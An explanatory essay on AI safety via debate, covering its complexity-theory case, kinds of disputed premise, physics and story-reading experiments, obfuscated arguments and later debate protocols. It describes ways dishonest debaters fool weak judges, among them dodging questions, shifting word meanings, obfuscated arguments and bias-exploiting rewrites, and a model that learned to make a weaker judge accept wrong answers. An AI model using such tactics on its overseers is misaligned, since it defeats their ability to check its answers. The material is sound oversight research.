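# Can Debate Settle Disagreements About Premises?

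## What it means to dispute a premise in a debate

AI safety via debate is a proposed way to supervise AI systems that know more, or reason better, than the people who check their work. Two systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than either of them picks a winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) put the idea forward at OpenAI as a training method in *AI safety via debate*. They hoped that a system rewarded for winning debates would learn to give answers that hold up under attack. After training, it could answer questions without holding a debate.

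Debate suits disputes about reasoning, because an opponent can point to the faulty step. Many disagreements instead come from different starting assumptions about what happened, how likely something is, or what matters most. Two people who start from different assumptions can both reason correctly and still reach very different conclusions. Whether a debate helps them depends on what the judge can use to decide between their assumptions.

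### The debate game

Both debaters see the question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making brief statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and decides who won, under an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum (one debater's gain is the other's loss), so neither has any reason to leave the other's weak arguments unchallenged.

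The people running the game can't reward debaters directly for telling the truth, because they don't know what is true. The proposal therefore depends on the claim that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that holds, a liar will usually lose to an equally able opponent, and the best strategy for both debaters is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues noted that whether it holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

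The evidence so far is mixed. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model on mathematics problems, using a weaker model as the judge that assigned rewards. When the judge saw only the solutions, the stronger model soon learned to get it to accept wrong answers. When a critic argued against each solution, the judge stayed accurate for much longer. But the critics needed a word limit, because the judge favoured long critiques and critics without a limit won almost every debate by writing at length. Human judges have similar weaknesses. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, showed 369 people debates about detective puzzles, after rewriting one side's speeches in most of them to exploit a bias, for instance by adding jargon. The rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage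 points towards the rewritten side, and half of the rewritten speeches accused an innocent suspect.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the question of where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali is warmer, so a judge who decided at this point would pick Bob. Alice then says that the judge can't go to Bali because their passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them has nothing left to say that might change the judge's mind, and resigns.

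The question has now narrowed from a comparison of two places, with everything that could count for or against each, to how fast a passport office works, which the judge can look up. OpenAI's announcement for general readers, *AI safety via debate* (2018), describes this as focusing on "simpler and simpler factual disputes". The debaters never discuss Bali's beaches or the mild Alaskan summer. Each has to stick to one line of argument. If Alice had responded to Bali by suddenly switching to Hawaii, she should have lost, because Bali was enough to beat Alaska.

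The example is also an easy case for debate. Irving and colleagues assume that the judge can rank any two destinations, and the judge is the person going on holiday. If she likes warm places, neither debater will dispute that preference.

### Why one line of argument might be enough

Their case for following a single line comes from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time and memory a computer needs to solve them. They replace the human judge with a fast program, meaning one whose running time grows only as a fixed power of the question's length. Alone, the program can answer only questions that are easy to compute, which form the class P. If a powerful system supplies a solution to check, the program can also handle questions in the class NP, whose answers are hard to find but easy to verify, like a filled-in sudoku.

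In a two-turn debate, a second system, Bob, attacks the solution. Alice wins if there is some statement *x* such that, for every reply *y* Bob could make, the program rules in her favour. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every" to this condition. If the number of turns can grow as a fixed power of the question's length, the same fast program can decide every problem in PSPACE. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and no limit on time, including perfect play in a turn-limited version of Go.

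Suppose, for example, that Alice states how many primes there are below some enormous number. Bob thinks her total is wrong, so she must also give the count for the lower half of the range, which fixes the count for the upper half by subtraction. If her total is wrong, at least one of the half counts is wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, and they repeat the process until they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to add, subtract and check whether that number is prime. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that, for any problem this kind of debate can decide, the number of bits of the transcript the judge needs to read grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size.

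All of this assumes that the judge gets the final small claim right. Irving and colleagues describe the judges in their theory as "limited but free of error". In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) study people questioning a language model and point out that a check that takes an algorithm almost no computation can still be hard for a person. Plans for real systems nevertheless leave the last step to people. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), the debaters focus on one branch of the argument, and human judges decide only the final sub-problem.

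### Premises, inferences and five kinds of dispute

A premise is a claim that an argument starts from and does not itself prove. An inference is a step from claims already granted to a further claim. A judge is in a different position when ruling on each, as an example by Irving and colleagues shows. Two debaters disagree about a proof in category theory, which the judge has never studied. They agree that a certain "free functor" is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique. They disagree about whether the free functor is therefore unique. The judge can rule on that inference without understanding the technical terms.

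Suppose instead that Alice had denied that left adjoints are unique. The judge couldn't settle this by checking her logic, because she is rejecting a premise and has made no faulty step. The judge would have to know some category theory or trust someone who does.

Irving and colleagues worried about a more awkward case, in which both debaters accept a premise and the judge does not. Neither debater has a reason to argue for the premise, so an honest debater can lose with a sound argument because the judge rejects it. People tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, which psychologists call belief bias.

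Premises differ in what could settle them. Take a family arguing about whether a father of 84 should give up driving.

| Kind of premise | What it concerns | In the family's argument |
|---|---|---|
| Premise about meaning | What a word or claim means | A "safe driver" is one who has had no accidents |
| Premise about the record | Something the family can check against a text, document or measurement that both sides accept | He paid a garage to repair two dented doors in March |
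| Premise of expert fact | Something with a true answer that the judge lacks the knowledge to check | His new tablets slow a person's reactions |
| Premise about probability | How likely something is | He is unlikely to have a serious crash in the next year |
| Value premise | What is right, fair or more important | His independence matters more than a small added risk to other people |

The garage bill settles the dispute about the doors if somebody produces it. Irving and colleagues note that debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if nobody reveals the coin. The family can deal with "safe driver" by agreeing on a definition, or by dropping the phrase and asking about his reactions directly. A pharmacist probably knows whether the claim about the tablets is true, but the family can't work it out on their own. An insurer's figures would help them estimate the chance of a crash, but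 the family could still disagree about whether to compare him with all men of 84 or only those who have never had an accident. They can't settle how much his independence is worth by consulting any of these sources.

A premise can move from one category to another. If everyone accepts the leaflet in the tablet box as authoritative, the claim about his reactions becomes a premise about the record. Much of good debating consists of converting premises the judge can't check into ones she can.

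### Eight claims and one judge

Suppose Alice's answer depends on eight claims, all of which must be true, and Bob knows that the sixth is false. In the first round, he says the error is among claims five to eight. In the second, he says it is in five or six, and in the third, he says it is in six. Each round halves the number of claims in dispute, so three rounds are enough for eight claims and ten are enough for 1,024. The judge then only has to decide whether claim six is true.

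Let *q* be the probability that the judge decides the disputed claim correctly. Bob wins, as he should, if she finds the claim false, and Alice wins with a wrong answer if she finds it true, so the verdict is right with probability *q*. At *q* = 0.5, the debate is no more reliable for the family, or the AI company, than a coin toss. The probability of a right verdict doesn't depend on the number of claims or on Bob's skill in finding the bad one.

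Clumsy narrowing makes the verdict less accurate when the judge is better than chance. Suppose Bob reaches the false claim with probability *r* and otherwise attacks a true one, and the judge rules correctly with probability *q* in both cases. If Bob attacks a true claim, a correct ruling makes Alice win even though her answer is wrong. The verdict is therefore right with probability *rq* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *q*). If *q* > 0.5, this probability is highest at *r* = 1, where it equals *q*. If *q* = 0.5, it is 0.5 whatever Bob does.

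The example doesn't cover arguments that combine many weak pieces of evidence, where the conclusion can still hold if one claim is false. Irving and colleagues suggest making debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated their confidence in it.

A majority vote of several judges, which Irving and colleagues mention, can raise the ceiling. Three judges who err independently, each with *q* = 0.9, reach the right verdict about 97% of the time. With *q* = 0.5 three are no better than one, and with *q* = 0.4 the majority is right only about 35% of the time. Accuracy below a half is plausible because judges can start out believing the false claim. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between a true and a false statement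 about unfamiliar science and technology. The sample mixed judges with true and false beliefs about the general topic. They chose correctly 41.3% of the time before a debate and 57.6% after reading one. What the debaters say about the last claim can therefore raise *q*, and the rewritten speeches in the experiment by Liu and colleagues suggest that *q* can also fall.

Another approach is to avoid relying on claims that judges get wrong. A post from the UK AI Security Institute, *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, assumes that judges err on at most a small fraction of questions and that nobody knows which ones. The attacking debater may overrule the judge on that fraction, so the defender wins only with an argument that would survive any such set of errors. A commenter asked how anyone could measure the fraction when many of the questions have no known answers. One reply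 was that people with more expertise and time can sometimes supply better answers.

That reply doesn't help much with a value premise. By definition, *q* is the probability that the judge's decision matches the correct answer. If the final claim in the debate is that a father's independence matters more than a small added risk to others, and thoughtful people disagree about it, there is no agreed answer to match, so *q* is undefined rather than low. A moral realist, who holds that moral claims are true or false whatever anyone thinks, may reply that a correct answer still exists. Perhaps it does, but no experimenter knows it, so nobody can measure *q*. An experimenter can measure how often the judge agrees with a majority or gives the same verdict a week later, but a judge could score well on both and still be wrong.

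Formal work avoids the problem by assumption. Zhang and colleagues include only statements with a definite truth value in their model. They also note that formal analyses of debate treat human judgments as defining what is correct, which amounts to setting *q* = 1. Irving and colleagues did not think such assumptions were enough and called for experiments on moral questions with biased judges.

### What a debate has to beat

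Testing whether debate helps judges requires comparing their accuracy with that of similar judges who had no debate. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, found that people who judged debates about stories they could not read gave the right answer 84% of the time. For comparison, they invented consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge may ask questions. The experimenters assign the adviser's side at random, so the adviser is right about half the time. Judges in consultancy were right 74% of the time. The adviser had twice as much space per round as each debater, so the ten-point gap is unlikely to be because debate judges had more to read.

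The lowest baseline is direct answering, in which the judge answers without a debater or adviser. In that experiment, its accuracy would have been close to 50%, because the stories were fiction and the judge's opening estimate was between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates. A single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time could produce most of the improvement from there to 84%.

Judges are sometimes fairly accurate even without a debate. When Carro and colleagues used the AI model GPT-5.2 as a judge, it was right 85% of the time before a debate and about 90% of the time after, so the result is weaker support for debate than the 90% alone would suggest.

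Consultancy is also an easy baseline to beat, because its adviser is often made to argue for a wrong answer. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that debate beat consultancy on every task they tried, with AI models as debaters and judges. Debate clearly beat direct answering only when the judge could not see the source article. On mathematics, logic and similar tasks, where the judge and debaters saw the same question, its advantage over direct answering was small or absent. The comparison with consultancy alone would therefore wrongly suggest that debate helps with mathematics. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, use a fairer version called open consultancy, in which the adviser defends its own answer. Adding a critic helped the judge in three of the five pairs of models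 they tested.

Hiding the article creates information asymmetry, meaning the debaters can see material that the judge cannot. Irving and colleagues relied on it in 2018 because most AI systems were then weaker than people, so the debaters' advantage had to come from knowing more than the judge. In their one experiment, two programs could see a handwritten digit and took turns revealing six of its pixels to an image classifier, which acted as the judge. One program argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and neither could misreport a pixel. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time when given six random pixels, while the honest program won 88.9% of the debates. That figure fell to 74.4% when the other program did not have to name its false digit in advance.

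Under capability asymmetry, everyone sees the same material, but the debaters know more or reason better than the judge. Carro and colleagues used this setup in their experiment with people, where a strong AI model argued both sides before non-expert judges and there was no hidden text to quote.

When a debate is about a text the judge can't see, it can end in a quotation that both sides accept, so the last premise left to judge is about what the text says. Without a hidden text, the debate may end in a premise of expert fact that the judge cannot check. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage in the reading experiments shrinks once the judge can see the passage, which suggests that part of the benefit came from the debaters finding evidence for the judge.

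## Physics debates between people, and what cross-examination added

A team at OpenAI spent the second half of 2019 testing debate using people in place of AI systems. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues compare the problem to hiring a physicist. If a layperson pays the physicist according to how good the answers look, the physicist has little reason to avoid lazy or wrong answers. The team wanted rules under which a judge who knows little physics could still reward the right answer.

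Two people who understood the question debated it. One honestly defended the correct answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one. The judge had at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. No text was hidden from the judge, so the debaters' only advantage was that they understood the physics better.

The questions came from the puzzle book *Thinking Physics*. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble floats in water, and the debaters argue about whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when the ice melts. The level stays the same because floating ice pushes aside its own weight of water and melts into that same amount of water. The air in the bubble weighs almost nothing, so it doesn't affect the answer.

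The choice of questions limited the kinds of premise that could come up. The team dropped a puzzle about slinkies because, although videos show what a slinky does, nobody on the team could explain why. They didn't expect debate to work when a debater's only argument was that something had been observed. This excluded disputes that a record, such as a video, could settle. They also dropped questions that turned out to have a reasonable case for a second answer, which should have kept out disputes about meaning, but those disputes still came up.

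The team aimed for more than 90% correct verdicts but reported no accuracy figures, and they tested the rules mostly among themselves. So their work is better evidence of how debates go wrong than of how often they do.

### The rules that failed

In the first version, debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text, and online workers rushed through the transcripts. The team then brought in careful judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate, but the debates still didn't work reliably.

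The main problem was that the honest debater couldn't get a straight answer from the opponent. In a debate about a floating iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly and its density varied. The opponent understood the question but pretended not to, asked what "the density varying" meant, and added a new question to change the subject. Judges lost track of which objections had been answered.

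The team replaced free text with structured rounds. Both debaters write at the same time. Each supports an answer with two to four short claims, then objects to the other's claims. A debater can concede an objection or contest it. One contested objection becomes the subject of the next round, and the judge's decision on the last round settles the whole debate. Judges may take as true anything that both debaters accept.

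More rule changes followed in 2020, which Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, list along with the failures behind them.

| What went wrong | Change to the rules |
|---|---|
| The dishonest debater dodged questions and steered the debate away from weak points | Structured rounds, each about one contested objection |
| The debater who set the framework for the problem gained an advantage | Both debaters write at the same time, and both must argue for an answer as well as attack one |
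| Every claim was true, but together they misled the judge | Debaters may dispute whether the claims in a round support the answer |
| A debater's words changed meaning from one round to the next | Cross-examination of an earlier copy of the debater |
| A debater kept returning to the same question | Debaters pay part of their score to choose the next topic |
| Overstating one's confidence won debates | Scores depend on how accurate a debater's probabilities are |

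The last problem is that judging debaters by whose estimate was closer to the actual outcome can reward exaggeration. If a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98% while the other says 99.99%, the debater who exaggerates wins 98% of the time.

Barnes and Christiano also changed how they picked judges. They accepted people who answered all five questions correctly on a test of attention and critical reasoning but got at least one easy physics question wrong. These judges were well equipped to spot a faulty inference, but not to check a premise that depended on expert knowledge.

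### How a vague claim wins

In another iceberg debate, the iceberg contained a large pocket of air. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and pushes aside more water, so the tub overflows. The premise is that the iceberg pushes aside more water, and the inference is that the tub therefore overflows.

Whether the premise is true depends on what "the iceberg" means. If it means the ice alone, the premise is true, because more ice is under water once the air has gone. But the inference fails, because the extra ice only fills the space the air left, so nothing overflows. If "the iceberg" means the ice together with the trapped air, the inference holds, because an increase in displacement would raise the water. But the premise is false, because displacement doesn't increase.

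The debater never had to choose one meaning for "the iceberg". It meant the ice when the opponent attacked the premise, and the ice and the air when the opponent attacked the inference. Barnes and colleagues compare this to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which a speaker argues for a bold claim and retreats to a modest one under attack.

The honest debater had only 250 characters to explain the trick to a judge who already found displacement confusing, and the explanation worked only some of the time. Judges couldn't simply penalize vagueness, because the honest debater would inevitably be vague at times too. Narrowing the debate made the problem worse, because a short claim taken from a longer argument loses the context that showed what it meant.

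When the wording of the puzzle itself was unclear, Barnes and Christiano handled it more simply, by appointing a "question-definer" who ruled on what the question meant without seeing the debate. Any sensible ruling will do, because the debaters only need to be answering the same question. A debater's own unclear claims need a different remedy, because the debater knows what they mean and has a reason to keep them unclear.

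### Questioning an earlier copy

Cross-examination lets one debater question the other as they were when they made a claim. This is easy with an AI system because the operator can run the same model again with the later messages removed. Without those messages, the copy has no information about which part of its argument the opponent will attack, unlike a witness in court, who remembers the earlier questions and can guess where the lawyer is heading.

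The iceberg debate would go like this.

1. The dishonest debater writes that the iceberg's displacement increases, and the operator saves a copy of the debater at that moment.
2. Before attacking anything, the honest debater asks the copy whether "the iceberg's displacement" covers the ice and the air or only the ice.
3. The copy answers, in at most 200 characters.
4. The honest debater attacks whichever part of the argument that answer makes wrong, and shows the answer to the judge.

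If the copy answers "only the ice", the honest debater accepts the premise and disputes the inference, because more ice under water needn't mean more water pushed aside in total. If it answers "the ice and the air", the honest debater disputes the premise. The honest debater may ask the same question several times, perhaps ten, and show the judge any two answers that conflict. If the copy refuses to answer, the judge can see that the opponent is relying on a claim they won't explain.

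Nobody can copy a person, so the team devised substitutes for copying. In one, the debaters return to an earlier round whenever an answer surprises the questioner, and continue from there. In another, each debater has a teammate who has seen only the earlier part of the debate and answers questions for them.

Cross-examination also extends what debate can decide in theory, from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions can be exponentially long. Alice can commit to a solution too long for anyone to read, and Bob can ask a copy of her for any single piece of it. If she has not chosen a specific solution, her copies will contradict one another.

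A consistent claim can still be false. Suppose every copy says that "the iceberg" means the ice and the air, and that its displacement increases when the air escapes. The claim is now clear and the judge can't be shown a contradiction, but it is wrong. To recognize the error, the judge has to know that a floating object displaces its own weight of water and that losing the air hardly changes the weight. Cross-examination has turned a premise about meaning into a premise of expert fact, which is progress only if the honest debater can reduce it to something the judge knows. Agreement among ten copies also isn't independent confirmation, because they share the same mistakes and the same reasons to mislead.

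### Errors neither debater can find

In one physics debate, Beth Barnes argued both sides of whether water squirts farther from one pipe than from another. She was confident that, ignoring friction, it squirts equally far from both, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. As the dishonest debater, she argued that one pipe squirts farther, using Bernoulli's principle, which says that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong but, unlike the honest debaters in the earlier examples, couldn't find the mistake. Under the rules, an argument stands if the opponent can't show a flaw in it.

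Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem. In their method for producing such arguments, a debater starts with a false claim F and chooses a statement A that seems as likely to be true as false. The debater argues that A is true and that A implies F. One of these claims must be false, since together they would prove F, but neither debater knows which. The debater then defends each claim in the same way, using a new uncertain statement. Every round doubles the number of claims, and exactly one of them is always false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, each with the same small chance of being the false one.

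In the earlier example with eight claims, Bob knew which half contained the error, so he found it in three rounds. Here he can only guess, and he ends up at the false claim in one debate out of 1,024. In the others, even a judge who never makes a mistake would find that the last claim is true and give Alice a win she doesn't deserve. Cross-examination doesn't help, because Alice's earlier copies don't know where the error is either.

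A judge who distrusts long arguments may reject honest ones, which can be long too. When Barnes and Christiano began writing out honest arguments for two of the physics questions, each had about 30 claims before it was half finished. For the honest side to win on the final claims, the judge would often have had to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

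A commenter suggested that the honest debater could instead argue that the opponent's argument is of this suspicious type. One reply was that an expert's reasons for suspicion may be hard to defend in a debate. Someone who has solved many physics problems may correctly sense that an approach will get messy but have no argument that a layperson could check.

### False premises and bad steps

An argument of this kind can fail because one of its claims is false, or because a claim doesn't follow from its supporting claims. The difference matters to the judge once somebody finds the error.

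Barnes and Christiano give an example from cryptography of an argument with a false premise that is extremely hard to find. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. A dishonest debater says that it has no factors, divides the smaller numbers into ranges, and claims that no range contains one. The conclusion follows from these premises, but at least one of them is false. Both debaters can run a quick test proving that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows an efficient way to find them. If someone did name a factor, the judge could easily check it by dividing.

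Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would defeat a real debate, because the honest debater could explain why searching for factors is much harder than running the test. They were more worried about arguments like the ones in physics, where the honest and dishonest versions look alike.

In other arguments, every premise is true but a step doesn't follow. The iceberg argument is like this if "the iceberg" means only the ice. A judge who is shown the bad step may be able to reject it without knowing any physics, by noticing that an increase in one part of a total doesn't mean the total has increased. But when the flaw is a false premise that takes expertise to check, such as one about how pressure behaves in a narrowing pipe, the judge may be unable to tell that it's false even after Bob has found it.

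The debaters may not know whether they are looking for a false premise or a bad inference. In the recipe, "A implies F" is an inference that the dishonest debater has written down as a claim. The error is in that inference if A is true, and in the premise if A is false. Barnes couldn't find the mistake in her argument about the pipes, so she couldn't tell whether one of its claims was false or Bernoulli's principle didn't apply as she had used it.

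### Writing everything out

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids obfuscated arguments by making Alice write out her whole argument in steps that a person could check. Bob reads all of it and points to a bad step, and the judge checks only that step. The method is "doubly efficient" because the honest debater needs little more computing power than it takes to solve the problem, and the judge needs far less. It works only for problems where Alice can write such an argument at a manageable length.

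The paper treats human judgement as an oracle, which in computer science is a box that answers questions without showing how it works. It treats search results and sensor readings the same way. It therefore makes no distinction between premises about the record, premises of expert fact and value premises, and the right answer to each is whatever the oracle returns.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a review of research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. Alice leaves out a study and says there is a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob objects, the judge asks a number of people. Alice wins if close to three-quarters of them say they see a clear flaw, even if the study is sound, because her task was to predict what people would say. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that human judgement is fallible, but they leave open what happens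 when people are wrong about some of the questions.

They also require that small changes in people's answers have a limited effect on the conclusion. Let *K* be the most by which the argument can magnify such a change. The number of human answers the judge needs then depends on *K* and not on the length of the argument, but it can still be very large. With the constants in their published protocol, *K* = 1 would require about 20 million answers, so the result concerns how that number grows and isn't a practical guide to how many answers to collect.

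### Putting probabilities on subclaims

Debate is appealing because the debaters can skip most of the argument and concentrate on one part, and writing everything out loses much of that advantage. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) keep it by giving the debaters different jobs. Alice, the prover, breaks her answer into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true, without having to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If she got the direction right, her reward increases with the size of his error. A person judges the last subclaim.

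Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims. Exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice can't pick out one where he is badly wrong, so she earns very little, and her obfuscated argument fails.

An honest Alice can look much the same. If all ten of her subclaims are true and Bob gives each a probability of 90%, he is only slightly wrong about any one of them, but his doubts can add up to a rejection of her answer. The protocol therefore works for her only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims can't have a large effect on the conclusion. More precisely, an argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being switched from its correct answer, so a lower ρ means a more stable argument.

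If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, which gives ρ = 4. If a conclusion instead needs ten claims all to be true, a 10% risk of error in each can be enough to make the conclusion certainly wrong, so ρ = 10. The number of debates needed to get a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ to the power of the number of rounds, so three rounds increase it by a factor of about 64 in the first case and 1,000 in the second.

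When Alice has no stable argument, the protocol rejects her answer even if it is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the safe side, and suggest that debaters could support mathematical claims with computer-checked proofs, which are sound but rarely stable. Their first preprint defined stability incorrectly, which left an error in the main theorem. Three of them found and fixed it. The corrected guarantee holds on average over many questions, not for each one.

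A later protocol removes that last limitation. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), Bob can win outright by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors. If she says that 50 out of 99 papers support her, he can object because one bad paper would overturn the majority. If she says that two-thirds support her when most don't, Bob can pick one of those papers at random, without knowing which are bad, and have at least a one-in-four chance of finding a false claim. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that uses human judgement only to answer questions can do substantially better on these problems.

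Bob no longer has to locate the false premise, but a person still has to recognise it when the debate reaches it, and all these proofs assume the person's answer is correct. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, drop the second debater and allow for some human error. In one of their methods, a single AI system proves its answer to a judge who does spot checks. The method requires that the answer wouldn't change if a small share of the human judgements were wrong. To meet that requirement, they suggest rephrasing questions, or asking several people and taking the majority answer. That should catch careless mistakes, but not a false belief that most of the people share.

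### Counting what the judge reads

*Debate is efficient with your time* defines Debate Query Complexity as the smallest number of bits of a debate that the judge must read to be sure of deciding correctly. In one of the paper's protocols, Alice writes down the output of every logic gate in a computation, and Bob gives the address of a gate whose output he says is wrong. The judge reads the address, the gate's output and its two inputs. For a computation with about a million gates, that is 23 bits, 20 of which are the address.

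The judge decides whether a single gate, such as an AND gate, has the right output for its inputs. Anyone can do that, so counting bits is a fair measure of effort here. It would be a poor measure for a debate that ended in a premise about fluid pressure or a value premise, although each could also count as one query. The proofs assume debaters with unlimited computing power, and the authors leave questions about human values for later work.

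### The assumptions in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* describes a hypothetical AI company that uses an AI agent for its own research and trains it with prover-estimator debate. The paper lists what the company would have to show, including that the agent didn't hold back useful strategies during training and that its arguments are stable. If an argument isn't stable, the agent's answer isn't used.

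They assume "good human input", meaning that people, or models imitating people, reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions that reach them. This doesn't require people to be always right. The company would use the agent only where a few mistakes couldn't do serious harm, and would keep training it during use so that mistakes didn't become more common. But people would still have to judge well on the questions at the end of the debates, and the authors don't think anyone can yet make a strong case of this kind.

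They make the assumption easier to satisfy by excluding questions that involve value judgements and limiting the agent to topics on which they expect people to have less systematic bias. A typical task would be to work out how a piece of software should store information for reuse. But the exclusion may be hard to maintain, because they also want the agent to help staff prioritise research directions, which depends partly on what the staff think matters most.

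## Stories the judge cannot read: disputes about what a text says

The assumption that a person will judge the last claim correctly is easiest to defend when the premise is about the record, because the judge can look at the record. Many early experiments on debate used claims of this kind. The debaters argued about what happened in a short story that they had read and the judge had not.

The stories came from QuALITY (Question Answering with Long Input Texts, Yes!), a set of multiple-choice questions about texts of roughly 5,000 words, mostly science fiction. When the set was built, some readers had unlimited time to answer and others had only 45 seconds to look at the text. Debate researchers mostly used the hard questions, which most of the hurried readers got wrong and the unhurried readers got right. They kept only two of the four possible answers, the correct one and the most tempting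 wrong one.

Fiction suits these debates because nobody can work out from general knowledge why an alien ship in a story has captured its passengers. Both sides also accept the text as authoritative, because a story can't be wrong about its own events, whereas a scientific paper can be mistaken even when a debater quotes it accurately.

The correct answer isn't always stated in the text, however. Researchers counted an answer as correct if the question's writer had marked it as correct and careful readers agreed. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) kept only questions that every unhurried reader answered correctly and considered unambiguous. This made accuracy measurable, but it limited the results to disagreements that reading the whole story would settle.

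### Quotations helped and arguments did not

The first experiments found no benefit from debate. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 writers to argue for assigned answers in up to 500 characters each and to pick one to three passages from the story as evidence. The 194 judges had 90 seconds per question, during which they could look at the story. Depending on the condition, they saw it alone, with both sides' passages, or with the passages and the arguments.

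Judges were least accurate with the story alone and most accurate with the story and the passages. Adding the arguments didn't help. Judges who said they had read the passages did better than those who hadn't, but reading the arguments made no significant difference.

One possible explanation was that the writers never answered each other. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, added a round of counter-arguments, chose 16 judges who had done well in a trial, and gave them up to five minutes per judgment. The judges were right 74.8% of the time with only the story and passages, 72.8% when they also had the arguments, and 72.2% after the counter-arguments. The differences weren't statistically significant.

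These results are weaker evidence against debate than the titles suggest. The comparison group already had the passages that both sides had picked, which are a large part of what a debate gives a judge. The experiments show only that a few hundred characters of argument didn't help people who had those passages and could also skim the story.

### How the quotation tool works

A judge who can't open the story needs to know whether a quotation from it is genuine. Michael and colleagues highlighted verified quotations in yellow. Khan and colleagues, whose debaters were AI models, used a program to check quotations.

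1. The debater puts tags around the words it is quoting.
2. The program removes punctuation and capital letters from both the quotation and the story, then searches the story for exactly those words.
3. If it finds them, it labels the quotation as verified, and otherwise as unverified.
4. The judge reads the argument with these labels, under an instruction to trust only verified quotations.

The program ignores quotations without tags and everything else in the argument. AI judges sometimes believed unverified quotations despite the instruction.

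A question from the two-round experiment by Parrish and colleagues shows a limit of checking quotations against the text. The question was what an alien ship that had captured some people was mainly concerned with. The correct answer was delivering them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one was delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. Both writers quoted the line in which the ship's machine says its masters will be "displeased with me if you arrive in a damaged condition". Searching for the line would show whether it is in the story, but not who the masters are. One writer argued that wanting captives unharmed is typical of bounty hunters, and the other replied that the story never mentions bounty hunters.

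The first writer had also left out a line from elsewhere in the story, where the machine says, "My masters merely wish to question and examine you". This line appeared in a counter-argument, but it shows only what the machine told the people it had kidnapped, so the judge still has to decide whether to believe it.

A quotation can also mislead by leaving out the words around it. If a story said "Nobody believed that the captain had stolen the fuel", the words "the captain had stolen the fuel" would pass the check. So would a question quoted as a statement, because the program ignores punctuation. An opponent can correct this by quoting the whole sentence.

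No quotation can show that a story never mentions bounty hunters. In a debate, the judge has to rely on the other debater, who would presumably have quoted a passage mentioning one if it existed. In consultancy, the judge hears from only one adviser and has no such help. Khan and colleagues found that when the adviser produced no contrary evidence, judges had great difficulty telling whether none existed or the adviser was hiding it.

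### People and AI models as debaters

In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges saw only the parts of the story that debaters quoted, and they were right in 84% of debates. The 19 participants included 12 members of New York University's debate team. Debaters could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation. The judge decided when to end the debate and lost a little of her score for each extra round.

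The debates revealed only 3.5% of the story on average. Michael and colleagues estimated that even a judge who had read the whole story would score about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked as correct. A small, well-chosen part of the text therefore brought judges most of the way from the accuracy of guessing to that 92.5%.

Consultancy did worse than debate even though advisers quoted more of the story per round than the two debaters combined, about 402 new characters of text compared with 362. A dishonest adviser could choose all of the quoted text. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of the adviser.

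In a debate, the opponent can supply that evidence, but in 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. In a quarter of them, the judge had stopped after one round, before either debater could reply to the other. Both figures are rough because they come from only about two dozen wrong verdicts.

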